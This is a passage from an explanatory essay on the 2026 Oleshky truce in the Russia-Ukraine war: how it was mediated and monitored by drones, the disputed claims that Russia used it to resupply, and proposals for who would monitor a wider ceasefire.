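The truce at Oleshky lasted longer, from 3 a.m. on 27 October to about 11 p.m. on 1 November, or 140 hours. Cook's *Evacuations from besieged Melania Trump ceasefire city begin* (2026) reported that about 2,000 people were still living in the Russian-occupied town, across the Dnipro from Kherson, with little food, medicine or clean water, and that the roads were heavily mined. Melania Trump, the American first lady, mediated the truce so that aid could enter and residents could leave. On the first day, the two sides extended it beyond the town to protect aid convoys, according to Murdoch's *Oleshky ceasefire expands beyond occupied town as truce holds without reported violations* (2026). David Arakhamia, one of Ukraine's negotiators, called it the biggest de-escalation since 2022 (Meduza's *Ukraine says ceasefire in Oleshky will last until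 November 1* (2026)).

No international mission monitored the truce. For the first 24 hours there was no procedure for dealing with incidents, because the negotiators had forgotten to set one up, according to Arakhamia. Each side soon accused the other of moving ammunition, citing its own intelligence. The negotiators then let each side keep two drones in the air, so that any accusation would have video to support it (24 Kanal's *Во время перемирия в Олешках стороны следили друг за другом с помощью дронов* (2026)). Ukrainian and Russian officers also communicated directly, according to Altman's *Ukraine Regretting White House-Brokered Temporary Ceasefire In Strategic Riverside Town Of Oleshky* (2026).

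The truce worked as a humanitarian operation. Russian troops cleared mines from the roads until 29 October, and aid followed. Nearly 800 people left, and neither government reported a violation while the truce lasted (Rushton, *Russia exploits ceasefire to mask military movements, General Staff says*, 2026). Russia's human rights commissioner, Yana Lantratova, said afterwards that there had been no violations (The Moscow Times, *Oleshky Ceasefire and Aid Operation End Without Any Violations, Lantratova Says*, 2026).

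### Did Russia use the truce to resupply?

The Institute for the Study of War had warned during the truce that Russia might use it to rebuild its forces (Zoria, 2026, *Russia may use the Oleshky truce to rebuild its forces, ISW warns*). On 2 November, Ukraine's General Staff said Russia had done so, accusing it of rotating troops, strengthening positions, delivering ammunition and putting up more anti-drone nets over roads. Sky News broadcast Ukrainian drone footage of armoured and supply vehicles, and Ukrainian marines told the channel the vehicles had nothing to do with the aid operation.

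Ukrainian officials disagree about how much this mattered. Oleksandr Prokudin, the governor of Kherson region, said that Russia had restored almost everything Ukraine had spent about a year destroying there. Arakhamia thought there might have been some regrouping, but on too small a scale to harm Ukraine's positions. Each has a reason for his view, since Arakhamia negotiated the truce and Prokudin's region is attacked from across the river. Altman could not verify Prokudin's claims, and Russia had not officially responded to them by 11 November.

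The footage is good evidence that military vehicles moved, but not of how many there were or what they carried. Some movement was legitimate because Russian troops had to clear the roads. But according to 24 Kanal, the two sides had agreed to ban vehicle movements during the evacuation. If the ban covered the vehicles in the footage, Russia broke the agreement without firing a shot. This could explain how both governments reported no violations during a truce that Ukraine later said Russia had exploited.

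Two drones per side were enough to check a particular accusation, but probably too few to count everything that entered the area. A third party could have photographed the positions before the truce began, listed the vehicles allowed in for mine clearance and aid, and recorded everything else on the roads. Comparing those photographs with new ones from the last day would have helped to show whether Prokudin or Arakhamia was closer to the truth, though it wouldn't have shown what soldiers had stored in basements.

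The Oleshky truce led officers from Ukraine, Russia and the United States to write a document, by 7 November, on how to monitor a truce and record violations. Ukraine planned to test it during another humanitarian mission (UNN's *Украина, США и рф разработали механизм перемирия* (2026)). Ukrainian officials hoped that Oleshky could be a model for wider de-escalation (Raufoglu's *Ukraine Hopes Oleshky Can Serve As Model For Wider Truce*). A general ceasefire would be a much harder test. At Oleshky both governments wanted the aid operation to succeed, the truce had a fixed end, and the fighting continued elsewhere, so neither had to give up the war to keep the truce.

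### Who would run the system?

Diplomats have discussed using machines to monitor a ceasefire since early 2025, but they have not settled who would do the monitoring. A 20-point draft that President Zelensky presented in December 2025 included a mechanism to watch the line of contact with satellites and other uncrewed equipment. In January 2026, the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European governments that support Ukraine, announced plans in Paris for a monitoring mechanism led by the United States. Coalition members would contribute to it. A special commission would address breaches by deciding who was responsible and choosing a remedy, which would fill two of the biggest gaps in the SMM's mandate.

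At a meeting in Berlin on 19 November 2026, American envoys discussed a security guarantee for Ukraine modelled on Article 5, the NATO clause under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But American negotiators had privately ruled out sending troops to Ukraine or setting up bases there, according to Zadorozhnyy's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). Zelensky said it was still unclear who would defend Ukraine under such a guarantee, and wanted the answer in writing.

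The United States could still lead the monitoring without troops or bases in Ukraine. It could supply satellite images and analysts based abroad, and American civilians could operate sensors on the ground, as they did in Sinai. Long-range drones could take off from a neighbouring country, but would use part of each flight to reach the front. Other countries would have to provide patrols and repair crews, and protect them.

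European troops might do some of the monitoring. France and Britain signed a declaration with Ukraine in January 2026 on sending forces after a ceasefire. President Macron said in March 2025 that such troops would not be stationed at the front, but would respond if Russia attacked them. They would therefore mainly deter a new invasion, and someone else would have to watch the line of contact. Because these troops could return fire, a false report of a Russian attack could bring NATO members' soldiers into the fighting.

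Russia rejects the plan. Its foreign ministry said in January 2026 that Western troops in Ukraine would be legitimate targets, and Zadorozhnyy found that Russia still opposed the proposed guarantees in November. Negotiators may struggle to find guarantees that are strong enough for Ukraine and would deter Russia, but that Russia would still accept.

Russia would probably find an unarmed civilian mission easier to accept, as it did with the SMM in 2014. Negotiators could give the mission a mandate for several years so that it depends less on Russia's vote than the SMM did. Charap and colleagues also want the agreement to include regular reviews and to require new talks if one side keeps breaking its terms, because the Minsk process continued for years after both sides had missed its deadlines. But a party hoping for better terms could break the truce to force those talks.
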